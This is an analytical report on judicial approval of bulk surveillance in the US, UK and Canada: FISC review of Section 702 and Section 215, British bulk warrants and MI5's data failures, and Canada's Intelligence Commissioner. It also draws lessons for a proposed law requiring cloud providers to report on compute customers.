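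The workload would be heavy but possible. The FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported about 15,100 search terms for Americans in 2025, excluding the NSA's searches of data about messages, such as who contacted whom. If a judge spent an hour reviewing each term, the FISC's eleven judges would each need almost 1,400 hours a year. The majority's plan would require fewer reviews, since the court would have to act only when an agency wanted to read the results. Approving every Section 702 target individually would require about 23 times as many decisions as reviewing every search term.

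The majority's plan therefore looks practical, and it would require an independent judge's approval before an agent could read an American's messages. It would not protect foreigners such as the Dubai broker, whom the agencies could still search for without a judge. Its weakest point is the definition of "query", because an agency that can call a search a filter can avoid a warrant requirement just as the FBI avoided the rules on records and approvals. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that Congress should redefine the word to cover any attempt to find or access Americans' information, however the agency retrieves it.

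### How the faults came to light

The Justice Department or an agency found each of these faults and reported it to the FISC, which has no investigators to inspect an agency's computers. In 2016, the government reported the fault only after failing to mention it at a hearing.

The government deserves some credit for reporting its own failures, but judges often learned more by questioning it than from its first account. In 2011, the NSA counted domestic messages because Bates pressed it to. A judge who reviews individual applications depends just as much on the government's account, as the Carter Page case showed, and usually doesn't receive yearly audits of the agency's conduct.

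But the information often reached the court late. The court had been approving the program for about three years before it learned of the bundles. The FBI's deletion error began in 2020, and the court was still dealing with its effects in its 2025 opinions. By the time a judge can order a correction, an agency may already have read or shared the messages.

Because a refusal could shut down the whole program, judges usually approved it and demanded more reports. Only "about" collection and the FBI's first filter ended, and in both cases the agency dropped the practice before the judge ruled.

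Still, the court has been fairly effective once it knows about a problem and can measure it. The NSA would probably not have abandoned "about" collection if a judge had not withheld approval, and the FBI's searches for Americans are far less careless than they were.

In 2011, the NSA could check a sample of its stored transactions and estimate how many were domestic. The filter was a harder problem in 2025 because the Justice Department had no history of the filter's use to check, so the court could not find out how many Americans the FBI had searched for or whether it had good reason to do so.

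## Bulk warrants in the United Kingdom

British law already requires something similar to what the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's majority wanted for Section 702. Analysts generally need a judge-approved warrant for a specific person in Britain before they can search collected messages for that person's. A judge must also approve the warrants for the collection itself, which can cover millions of people. The judges very rarely refuse, and in 2018 and early 2019 they approved warrants without knowing that MI5, the domestic security service, was breaking the rules on deleting data.

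### Four bulk powers

A bulk warrant allows an agency to collect data about many people, most of whom it has no interest in. Only three agencies can apply for one: MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (often called MI6), which works abroad, and GCHQ, which specializes in communications. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provides for four kinds:

- Bulk interception warrants let an agency copy messages in transit, for instance from the fiber-optic cables that link Britain to other countries. The main aim must be to obtain messages that people abroad send or receive, or data about those messages.
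- Bulk communications data warrants require a phone or internet company to hand over records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.
- Bulk equipment interference warrants let an agency hack many phones or computers, again mainly to learn about people abroad.
- Bulk personal dataset warrants let an agency keep and search large sets of records about people, such as passport or travel records.

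David Anderson, a senior lawyer and former independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined these powers in 2016, while Parliament was debating the Act. He found a proven operational case for three of them and a distinct but unproven case for bulk hacking. The number of bulk hacking warrants rose from 10 in 2019 to 29 in 2024, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The report comes from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whose judges approve warrants and whose inspectors check how agencies use them.

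### From application to warrant

Suppose GCHQ learns of the Dubai broker who buys centrifuge parts, and wants to find the rest of his network. It can't name the other members in an ordinary warrant because it doesn't know who they are, so it asks the Foreign Secretary for a bulk interception warrant.

The minister must decide that the warrant is necessary for national security. GCHQ can also cite serious crime or the country's economic well-being, but only in addition to national security. The minister must also find that GCHQ has satisfactory arrangements for storing, sharing and deleting the material, and that the intrusion is proportionate to what GCHQ expects to gain. Judging proportionality includes asking whether a less intrusive method would work.

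A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, then reviews the minister's decision, an arrangement known as the "double lock". The Commissioner applies the principles that British courts use when somebody challenges a government decision, rather than deciding from scratch whether the warrant is a good idea. Where the decision affects a basic right such as privacy, those principles include asking whether the interference is proportionate, so the Commissioner has to consider the merits to some extent.

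A Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the others, to decide. If he also refuses, GCHQ cannot use the warrant.

Each bulk warrant must state the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the data. The agencies keep a secret central list of these purposes, a minister approves each entry, and the Prime Minister reviews the list every year. By law, a purpose has to be more detailed than "national security". For the broker, the purpose might be to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology.

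In practice, the purposes do little to limit an individual warrant. The Act lets a warrant include every purpose on the list, and IPCO reports that the agencies rely on the full range in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. They have never applied to modify a purpose. IPCO thinks this may mean some descriptions are too general, although it may also reflect the agencies' need to respond quickly to a crisis. It has been discussing with the government whether the purposes for bulk interception could be more specific. Until they are, a Commissioner learns little from the list about how one warrant differs from another, much as the FISC learned little from a list of 193 countries about who the NSA would target.

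Warrants for interception, communications data and hacking last six months, and the minister and a Commissioner must both approve each renewal. These renewals come up twice as often as the FISC's reviews of Section 702. Dataset warrants also lasted six months until a 2024 law extended them to a year.

### Approving a category of datasets

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 also created a lighter system for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as collections of news articles or academic papers. In *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) had supported the idea, provided that a Judicial Commissioner approved the classification of each dataset, or class of datasets, as low-privacy.

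Under the new system, a Commissioner can approve a whole category of datasets for a year. An agency can then add any dataset that fits the category without asking a minister or a Commissioner. The definition of the category therefore almost entirely determines which datasets the agency can add, much as a compute threshold would determine what must be reported in a reporting scheme. When the agencies showed IPCO some draft applications shortly before the system began in October 2024, IPCO raised concerns about how they had defined the categories.

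IPCO also questioned a suggestion in the government's draft guidance that an agency's planned use of a dataset, such as building and testing machine-learning models, could help show that people had little expectation of privacy in it. IPCO agreed that the use matters but pointed out that some uses might suggest a greater expectation of privacy. A person who posts a holiday photograph online may not mind an agency using it to test image-compression software, but may object strongly to its use in training a face-recognition system.

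### Choosing what to read

After collection, analysts choose what to examine. They don't need a judge's approval for an individual search, such as one for a Dubai broker's messages, but each choice must be proportionate and necessary for one of the warrant's operational purposes.

Suppose the broker uses a freight agent in Bristol. If GCHQ knows that the agent is in Britain, it needs a "targeted examination warrant" before it can search intercepted material for the contents of her messages. The warrant names or describes her, and both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner have to approve it. In 2024, Commissioners considered 104 of these warrants for intercepted material and 105 for material from hacking, and approved all of them.

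This protection depends on where a person is, whereas Section 702's rules on searches depend mainly on whether the person is American. A visitor from Dubai has the protection while in London, but a British citizen who lives in Dubai doesn't.

It also covers only the contents of messages. An analyst can look up whom the freight agent phoned, or find her in a set of travel records, without an examination warrant. The government argues that analysts often need such data to work out where someone is, so they couldn't tell whether they needed a warrant until they had looked. That is a fair practical point, but the exemption leaves a large gap, because a year of call records can reveal who a person's friends and doctor are and where she sleeps.

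Since 2024, an analyst has needed a Commissioner's approval for any search of bulk intercepted messages that is intended or highly likely to find confidential journalistic material or identify a journalist's source. A similar rule covers material from bulk hacking. In 2024, Commissioners gave eight approvals for intercepted messages and 15 for hacked material. An agency that wants to keep confidential legal correspondence must also ask a Commissioner. Across all surveillance powers, Commissioners refused three of 144 such requests.

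### One refusal in 239

IPCO publishes the number of applications that Commissioners considered and refused. These are the figures for 2024, including renewals.

| Warrant | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | 27 | 0 |
| Bulk communications data | 24 | 0 |
| Bulk equipment interference | 29 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets, by class | 90 | 1 |
| Bulk personal datasets, specific | 69 | 0 |
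| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference | 3,036 | 8 |

Commissioners refused one of 239 bulk applications, or about 0.4 percent, and nine of 6,095 targeted ones, or about 0.15 percent. The difference is not meaningful, because the bulk rate would be zero without that one refusal. The report's table lists 89 approved warrants for class datasets, but a chart shows 98, perhaps because the digits were swapped.

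Approval rates are as weak a guide here as they were for the FISC. In 2024, Commissioners refused 13 applications in total and asked for clarification in 93 cases, or about seven for every refusal. In most of those cases, the agency supplied enough information or revised its application so that the Commissioner could approve it. But the 93 cases cover every power that Commissioners review, and IPCO doesn't reveal how many concerned bulk warrants or what changed as a result.

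Its figures for ordinary requests for communications data show how much a refusal rate can leave out. When the police want one suspect's phone records, for example, IPCO staff usually decide whether to approve the request. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected only 65 requests outright, or about one in 4,900, but they returned 29,129, about 9 percent, for more work, most often because the applicant hadn't shown that the request was necessary. A similar breakdown for bulk warrants would be much better evidence of how the Commissioners review applications than the zeros in the table.

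The commissioners' workload would allow careful reading. They considered roughly 7,200 applications in 2024, counting surveillance warrants and the requests about legal material. IPCO cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 that October and expects each to work 80 days a year, so each would handle about seven applications per working day. If they did nothing else, they could spend an hour on each application, compared with a median of three minutes for judges in Utah.

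### Canada approves in parts

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who works part time, has a similar job. He reviews the written reasons ministers give for authorizing the activities of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's equivalent of GCHQ, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). He approves an authorization if the reasons are reasonable.

The *2024 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2025) records 13 decisions. The Commissioner, Simon Noël, approved 11 authorizations in full, one with a condition, and one in part. The partly approved authorization was one of seven for the Communications Security Establishment.

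*Intelligence Commissioner's 2024 annual report* (2025), a post on the Canadian signals intelligence blog Lux Ex Umbra, quotes the decision. CSE wanted approval for a new class of activities, including research to develop new capabilities. Noël found contradictions in the file on how CSE would treat information about Canadians. The minister hadn't explained how some of that information could be "essential", which is the legal test for keeping it. The class was also so broad that the minister didn't seem to understand what it would include.

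The pattern continued the next year, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). Noël approved 13 of 14 authorizations in full. The remaining authorization listed nine classes of normally illegal acts that CSIS staff and informants could commit, for instance to keep their cover. He approved the eight classes that CSIS already had and refused the new one, partly because the minister had repeated the law's list of forbidden acts without explaining how it applied to the acts in question.

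From 2021 to 2025, Canadian commissioners made 58 decisions and gave less than full approval in ten of them, or 17 percent. This doesn't prove that they are stricter than their British counterparts, because a Canadian authorization can cover a whole program with many parts, so there is more to remove. A British agency may also drop a weak part after a request for clarification, and that change is never recorded as a refusal.

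But Canada's system has two advantages. A commissioner can reject one part of a program without shutting it all down. Noël also publishes his decisions, with secret details removed, so outsiders can see what he objected to and whether the agency fixed it. For example, CSE used to tell the minister that it "may" pick up information about Canadians, but after his comments it changed this to "will".

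He has also used short approvals to get information. In 2024, CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years, but it hadn't given him details of an incident in which it had kept information about Canadians for too long, so he approved one year. CSIS supplied the details, and he renewed the approval in 2025.

A refusal stops an activity only if the agency accepts that it needs approval. In 2022, Noël's predecessor refused one of CSE's proposed cybersecurity activities because it fell outside the law on authorizations. Lux Ex Umbra recounts that CSE went ahead anyway, on the theory that it did not need an authorization. Noël was not persuaded, but he could not rule on an activity that nobody had asked him to approve.

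### What MI5's approvers did not know

MI5 also kept data for too long, and for years it didn't tell the people who approved its warrants. Brick Court Chambers (2023), a group of barristers, explains that from late 2014 at least one MI5 computer system lacked proper safeguards for reviewing and deleting data. The system held material from bulk warrants, including personal datasets and communications data.

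MI5 told IPCO about the problem in early 2019. Sir Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, wrote that April that MI5's handling of the data had been "undoubtedly unlawful". He could not reconcile what MI5 had told the Judicial Commissioners with what it had known for a long time. He put MI5 in what he called, in effect, "special measures", which meant it would have to give the Commissioners more evidence than usual about its safeguards. They continued to approve its warrants after it made changes.

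Liberty, a civil liberties group, was already challenging the 2016 Act in the High Court in *Liberty v SSHD & SSFCA*. It added the argument that MI5's conduct showed the safeguards were "not effective in practice", even if they were adequate in theory. The High Court dismissed the challenge in July 2019.

Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International, then took MI5 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance. Their case dates from January 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *MI5 unlawfully collected and held millions of people's data*. Two barristers, Milford and Bethell (2023), write that MI5 conceded that it had broken the rules between 2016 and 2019 and that it should have reported this to the Commissioner's office.

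The tribunal ruled on January 30, 2023, that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. According to Blackstone Chambers' summary, it also found that successive Home Secretaries acted unlawfully when they granted warrants between December 2016 and April 2019, because they had not adequately inquired whether MI5 was following the law. The tribunal did not cancel the warrants.

The government's reply to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces, stressed that MI5 had been entitled to hold the material, had kept only a small part of it for too long, and had used it for valuable national security work. These points make the failure less alarming than the headlines suggested, but they don't explain why MI5 let ministers sign warrants based on a false understanding of its safeguards.

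Judicial Commissioners began approving bulk warrants in 2018, late in the period, but this double lock did not help because they relied on the same assurances from MI5 as the Home Secretary. A second approver does little to expose a false statement if both approvers get their information from the agency.

Unlike the FISC, IPCO has its own inspectors, who carried out 36 inspections of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence in 2024. In 2023, IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their records of laptops, USB sticks and other portable devices. Both agencies found that a considerable number of devices that might have held secret material were missing, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO also has a legal power to demand documents. It used this power after the Foreign Secretary refused to show it some assessments in July 2024, and his successor handed them over in September.

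The agencies also reported more of their own errors in 2024, 333 compared with 222 the year before. Of the 333, 120 concerned bulk personal datasets. IPCO attributes much of the increase to stricter audits at MI5 of the reasons staff give for examining datasets, and most of the errors were typing mistakes. A rising count can therefore be a good sign, since the data problem that began in 2014 went unreported for years.

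Reliance on MI5's word remains a weak point. The tribunal found in 2023 that MI5 had also failed to disclose the problem in an earlier case about whether its bulk data collection was lawful, and the campaigners applied to reopen judgments from 2016 and 2018, as the judges Singh and Lieven explain. In a more recent case, unrelated to bulk data, MI5 gave false evidence to the High Court and the tribunal about an informant known as Agent X. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct.

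### Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom

The most important judgment on bulk approval concerns the law Britain had before 2016. After Edward Snowden leaked details of American and British surveillance in 2013, the campaign group Big Brother Watch and other organizations and journalists complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court is separate from the EU and enforces the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Grand Chamber ruled on May 25, 2021.

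The judges accepted bulk interception in principle, because it can reveal threats that nobody yet suspects. But they held that the old British system violated the right to privacy, and identified three defects:

- A government minister authorized the warrants, with no approval from anyone independent of the government.
- Applications for warrants did not describe the categories of selectors that analysts would use to pick out messages.
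- Analysts could use a selector linked to a particular person, such as the broker's email address, without another official first checking the reason.

The judgment divides bulk interception into four stages. An agency first collects messages and stores them briefly, then automatically applies selectors to them. Analysts next examine the results, and finally the agency keeps, uses or shares what they found. The court considered that the intrusion on privacy grows at each stage. It therefore required "end-to-end safeguards": an assessment of necessity and proportionality at every stage, independent authorization at the outset, supervision during the operation, and independent review afterward.

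The court accepted that listing every selector in a warrant application might not be feasible, so it did not require a judge to approve each one. It asked for the application to list categories of selectors, and for internal approval of selectors that identify a person. Under this approach, an outside body approves the general plan and an official inside the agency approves the search for the broker.

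Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque thought this was far too permissive. He objected to surveillance of people who are not suspected of anything, wanted judges to authorize surveillance, and warned that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". His objection is strongest at the third stage, where an official who approves a colleague's selector may know the case well but works for the same agency and wants the same results.

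The 2016 Act fixes the first defect by involving a Judicial Commissioner. Whether it fixes the second is less clear, because operational purposes describe why analysts will search the data but not what kinds of selectors they will use. A Commissioner learns the kinds of selectors only if the agency includes them in the application or the Commissioner asks. The court also found that journalists had too little protection, which led to the current rule that a Commissioner must approve searches aimed at their confidential material.

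If this reasoning applied to compute reports, the government would need both approval for the reporting rule and safeguards for opening the weather company's file and sharing it with another department.

### Why the communications data warrant is the closest match

Of the four British powers, the bulk communications data warrant most resembles compute reporting. A company hands over its own business records on all the customers the warrant covers, without anyone first having to suspect any of them. The records include names, addresses, times and connections but not the contents of messages, much as a compute report might include usage and identity but not a customer's code or training data.

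The warrant must specify which company has to provide data and what kinds of data. A Judicial Commissioner therefore sees more about the companies involved than the FISC does. The Commissioner must also consider whether the demand is proportionate. For compute reporting, that would mean asking whether the government needs every report, or whether providers could keep the records and release them on request.

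Britain learned the value of precise warrants from its earlier practice. For years, ministers secretly used a vaguely worded 1984 law to make phone companies hand over these records, and the government admitted it only in November 2015. In July 2018 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that many of the orders were unlawful because the Foreign Secretary had, in effect, let GCHQ decide which data to demand. The 2024 American proposal for AI developers had a similar weakness because its questions were open-ended.

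In October 2020, in a case brought by Privacy International, the EU's highest court ruled that EU law does not allow a government to make phone companies pass everyone's traffic and location data to its security agencies, even to protect national security. The case concerned the 1984 law, and Britain had already left the EU. A compute-reporting rule with a high threshold would be easier to defend, since it would cover few customers and reveal much less about anyone's private life.

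Once an agency has the records, however, an analyst needs an operational purpose to look at them but not an examination warrant, even if the records are about someone in Britain. If a compute scheme copied this arrangement, officials could open the weather company's file without asking a judge, unless the law required a second approval.

Companies may also hand over records without a warrant. In 2023, IPCO found that MI5 had arranged for companies, some of them at least partly telecommunications businesses, to provide data voluntarily. GCHQ interpreted the rules in the same way. Official guidance told agencies not to invite telecommunications companies to disclose communications data by relying on exemptions in data protection law. The Commissioner ruled that both agencies had failed to take proper account of this guidance, but he accepted that following it strictly would be unworkable because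 the legal definition of a telecommunications company is so broad. The government removed the restriction in June 2025. A cloud provider that wanted to please the government could volunteer its compute records in the same way, and a law requiring warrants only for compulsory reports would not stop it.

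## The US program that collected everyone's telephone records

The nearest American equivalent of Britain's bulk communications data warrant began in May 2006. For most of the next nine years, the FISC ordered telephone companies to give the NSA records of their customers' calls, including local ones. The orders covered every customer without requiring suspicion of any of them, as a compute-reporting rule would. The legal argument for the program failed when ordinary courts examined it. But by 2014 the FISC was controlling searches of the records more strictly than it has ever controlled searches under Section 702.

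### Ninety days at a time

The NSA had collected call records since late 2001 on President Bush's authority alone. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the phone companies became nervous after *The New York Times* exposed a related program in December 2005. The government therefore sought a court order compelling them to help. It based its request on Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations.

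The government applied for a renewal about every 90 days. Each time, the judge issued a "primary order" that set the rules for the NSA, and a secret order to each company. Each company then had to send the NSA its new records every day. The records showed which numbers were on a call, when it took place and how long it lasted, but not what anyone said, the customers' names or the location of a mobile phone. The NSA could keep them for five years.

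A FISC judge noted in 2013 that the NSA had never received the records of all calls in the United States. *The Washington Post* reported in 2014 that it received less than 30 percent of them, largely because it struggled to process mobile-phone records. But customers of a company under a full order could not keep their records out of the program.

Analysts could search the records only by starting from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 NSA officials first had to find a "reasonable articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist group named in the court's order. This test requires specific facts but is easier to meet than probable cause. For example, an official could approve a man's phone number if one intelligence report said he had emailed a known terrorist to help with an attack and another gave the number. As with a Title I order, officials could not suspect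 an American solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects.

The court also limited searches to terrorism. An analyst tracking the Dubai broker's nuclear deals could not have used these records unless the broker had links to one of the listed groups.

The analyst could follow calls from a seed number through three "hops". The first hop covered the numbers in contact with the seed, the second covered the contacts of those numbers, and the third covered the contacts of the second-hop numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board assumed for illustration that each number had 75 new contacts. The first hop would then reach 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875.

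The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, but on those assumptions the results would have covered more than 120 million numbers. The real total was probably lower, because people share contacts. From late 2012, the court let the NSA copy the results of all approved seeds into a separate database. Analysts could search that database for any valid intelligence purpose, without suspecting anyone, so the strict test for a seed gave little protection to people three calls away from the seed.

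### How every record became "relevant"

When Congress first gave the FBI the power to obtain business records in 1998, it required specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act removed that requirement. In March 2006, Congress added a milder one, which was that the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Two months later, the government told the FISC that nearly all telephone records met this test.

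The government argued in its application that investigators didn't know which calls involved terrorists, and that they could find those calls by tracing contacts from a known number only if the NSA already held a large archive of calls. It concluded that the whole archive was relevant, even though almost none of the calls in it had anything to do with terrorism. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order that did not explain why he accepted this reasoning.

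No judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote an opinion explaining the approval until August 2013, almost three months after newspapers began reporting on the documents Edward Snowden leaked. By then, according to the government, 14 judges had approved the program on 34 occasions. The court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013), by Judge Claire Eagan, accepted that bulk collection was necessary to find the terrorists' calls and held that this necessity made all the records relevant. Eagan pointed out that Section 215 sets a lower standard than the similar law for criminal investigations, under which records must be "material" as well as relevant.

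Eagan also found that the collection did not violate the Fourth Amendment, relying on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a company. She reasoned that if one caller has no such protection, millions of callers together have none either. But she added that the court would not have approved the collection without the restrictions on how analysts could search the records.

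The majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board considered the argument about relevance circular. If a tool that searches everything makes everything relevant, the relevance requirement limits the government only to what its computers can process. Terrorists also use banks, hotels and libraries, so the same reasoning would justify collecting everyone's records from those. The government had offered only two facts, that terrorists use telephones and that its method needed bulk data, and neither was a reason to pick one record over another. In 2007, the FISC judge who refused to let the NSA choose its own targets had objected to a general finding about terrorist groups for the same reason.

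The majority found other conflicts with the text. Section 215 referred to "an" investigation, but the government listed many terrorist groups and declared the records relevant to all of the investigations into them. The law let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. It also didn't mention making a company send daily batches of records that didn't exist when the order was issued. The other two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading was at least reasonable and opposed ending the program.

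Ordinary federal judges also disagreed about whether the program was legal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper* recounts that a judge in New York upheld the program in December 2013, 11 days after a judge in Washington ruled the other way. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had brought the New York case as a Verizon customer, appealed.

The appeals court ruled for the ACLU on May 7, 2015. In *ACLU et al v Clapper*, Judge Gerard Lynch concluded that the program went beyond what Congress had authorized. In a passage that emptywheel reproduces, he compared the phone orders with ordinary subpoenas, which typically seek the records of one person or company under investigation and cover a particular period, and the phone orders had neither limit. According to Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*, the judges also noted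 that the government had conceded that a vast amount of the data was not directly relevant. The government called the data relevant because the NSA might find something in it at some unknown time in the future.

The government also argued that Congress had accepted its reading by extending Section 215 twice while the program was running. The appeals court rejected this argument because the public and many members of Congress knew nothing about the program. It did not decide whether the program was constitutional.

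The critics have the stronger case on relevance, because a test that every telephone record in the country passes does not limit which telephone records the government can collect. The government may have been right that its method needed a complete archive, but that shows only that the archive would be useful, not that every record in it was relevant.

The FISC's repeated approvals add little support to the government's argument, because for seven years no opponent appeared before the court to challenge it. Former FISC judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that they were comfortable hearing only the government's side on individual applications, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them assess new programs.

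### The alert list

In January 2009, Justice Department officials learned at an NSA briefing on the program about its "alert list" of phone numbers that interested the NSA's counterterrorism analysts. Each day a computer compared the list with the newly arrived call records and notified analysts of any match. The NSA had built the system before the court became involved and kept it running afterwards.

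On January 15, when the government first notified the court in writing, the list held 17,835 numbers and other identifiers. Only 1,935 of them, about 11 percent, had met the suspicion test, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009). The NSA had therefore broken the court's main rule every day since May 2006. The U.S. government's *Report of the US* (2009) records that the NSA shut down the list on January 24.

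The court had been relying on a false description. In August 2006, the NSA reported that the list had 3,980 numbers, that every foreign number had met the test, and that every American number either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that passed. The lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The government repeated much the same description in every later report.

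In its *Memorandum of US* (2009), the Justice Department admitted that these descriptions were inaccurate but asked the court to leave its order unchanged. The NSA explained that some staff thought the suspicion test applied only to "archived" records, not to records on their way into the archive. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and so, under that reading, could have decided when to obey the rule. Years later, the FBI avoided its own rules on searching Section 702 data in a similar way, by treating a search as a filter.

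The NSA had broken the same rule in other ways too:

- Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had tested. The analysts did not know they were using this database. The government reported this to the court in October 2008.
- The NSA changed its software to prevent such accidents, but two analysts then used another 280 untested foreign identifiers between December 2008 and January 2009.
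- A second automated tool had been searching the records with untested identifiers since 2006. The NSA discovered this on February 18, 2009, during a review of its own systems.

The NSA's director conceded that no single person had fully understood the system. On March 2, Walton wrote that the NSA had broken the privacy rules so often that this part of the program "has never functioned effectively". He was no longer confident that the government was doing its utmost to comply.

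Walton still let the collection continue, because the government insisted that it was vital to national security. But he barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence unless the court approved each search. The only exception was for an imminent threat to someone's life, and then the NSA had to inform the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. He also demanded evidence that the program was valuable enough to justify the intrusion on privacy. The NSA had pointed to 275 reports it had sent to the FBI, and said they had led to at least three preliminary investigations. Walton did not think that merely opening an investigation was particularly significant.

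The court let the NSA approve its own searches again in September 2009, after the agency had finished its review and accepted more detailed rules. But Donohue (2021), in *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, cites an order from that November about search results that the NSA had sent to an email list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training.

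The failures were serious, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no significant intentional misuse. The NSA checked its 275 reports and found that none resulted from searching for an untested number. Most violations after 2009 were minor, such as a report that reached the court on a Monday instead of the previous Friday.

Walton could also leave the records in place and block access to the database until the NSA fixed its systems, an option that judges reviewing Section 702 have mostly lacked.

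### A judge for every search term

On January 17, 2014, President Obama announced that the NSA would again need the court's approval before each search, except in an emergency, and that analysts could follow calls for only two hops. The FISC adopted both changes on February 5. The approval requirement had earlier been imposed as a penalty, but it was now a permanent rule.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report came out six days after the speech. The board's majority wanted to end the program altogether. For the meantime, it recommended the same two-hop limit but a weaker role for the court, which would have reviewed the NSA's reasons only after a search.

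If each number had 75 new contacts, as the board assumed, dropping the third hop cut the reach of a search from 427,575 numbers to 5,700, or by almost 99 percent. For people who had never spoken to a suspect, this was probably a greater protection than the judge's approval, because the judge ruled only on the seed number and not on the thousands of numbers connected to it.

Individual approval was practical because the NSA looked up so few people. By the government's count, the NSA had 423 approved search terms in 2013 and 161 in 2014. If the court's eleven judges had divided the 161 terms among themselves and spent a full working day on each, every judge would have needed about 15 days. Section 702 has far too many targets for judges to approve each one individually.

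Collection continued as before. When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2014) renewed the program that June, the government had again asked to receive bulk records every day. The program now had both kinds of approval, a general order that covered every customer and a separate finding for each person the NSA wanted to look up. The separate findings did protect against careless or improper searches, but they did not resolve the objection that Congress had never authorized the general order.

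The program also seemed to achieve little. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020, a second federal appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the program had been illegal.

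### The USA FREEDOM Act

Congress voted to end the program less than four weeks after the ruling in the ACLU's case. The USA FREEDOM Act, signed on June 2, 2015, banned bulk collection under Section 215 and required the government to base each application on a "specific selection term", such as one person's account. The term could not be an entire phone company that wasn't itself under investigation, or a broad region such as a state or a zip code. The FISC let the NSA restart bulk collection during the act's 180-day transition period, and the ACLU objected. The program stopped permanently at the end of November.

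Under the replacement, the phone companies would keep the records and the government would need the FISC's authorization to get them, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained while Congress was still debating the bill. A judge had to find a reasonable articulable suspicion that a search term was associated with international terrorism. The companies then sent the NSA the records within two hops of that term, every day for up to 180 days.

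The result was narrower than bulk collection but still enormous, as the government's yearly figures show.

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151,230,968 | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534,396,285 | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434,238,543 | 39.5 million |

These numbers overstate how many people the searches reached, because every call made a new record and the NSA could receive two records for the same call if two companies handled it. The 2018 records involved about 19 million phone numbers and similar identifiers, which is still more than 1.7 million for each target a judge had approved.

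The new system broke down too. In June 2018, the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it began deleting everything it had collected under the new system since 2015. ODNI dates the program's suspension to August 2019, and the law authorizing it expired in March 2020. The privacy board reported in February 2020 that the new system had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI didn't already have.

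The broader power over business records lapsed on the same day, but only for new cases. If an investigation or the offense behind it began before March 15, 2020, the FBI can still use the Patriot Act version, with a specific selection term. Otherwise the 1998 version applies again, as ODNI explains. It covers only airlines and other transport companies, hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and the FBI needs specific facts suggesting that the person whose records it seeks is a foreign power or its agent. In a new case, the FBI could seek a storage company's records on a tenant, but apparently not a cloud provider's records on a customer with 20,000 chips.

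### What a compute law could borrow

The 2014 arrangement would transfer fairly easily to compute reports. Providers could send the government a report on every customer above the threshold, and officials could see the totals. But an official who wanted to open the file of the company that simulates the weather would first have to give a judge specific facts about that company, such as signs that it was hiding its real owner.

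A law along these lines would have to define "opening" a file carefully. The definition should cover software as well as people, because the NSA's alert list automatically compared phone numbers with incoming records, and some staff thought the suspicion test did not apply to that. The law should also specify how far one approval extends. If permission to look up one company also opened the files of its investors, its customers and their customers, the judge's finding would mean as little as it did for phone numbers at the third hop.

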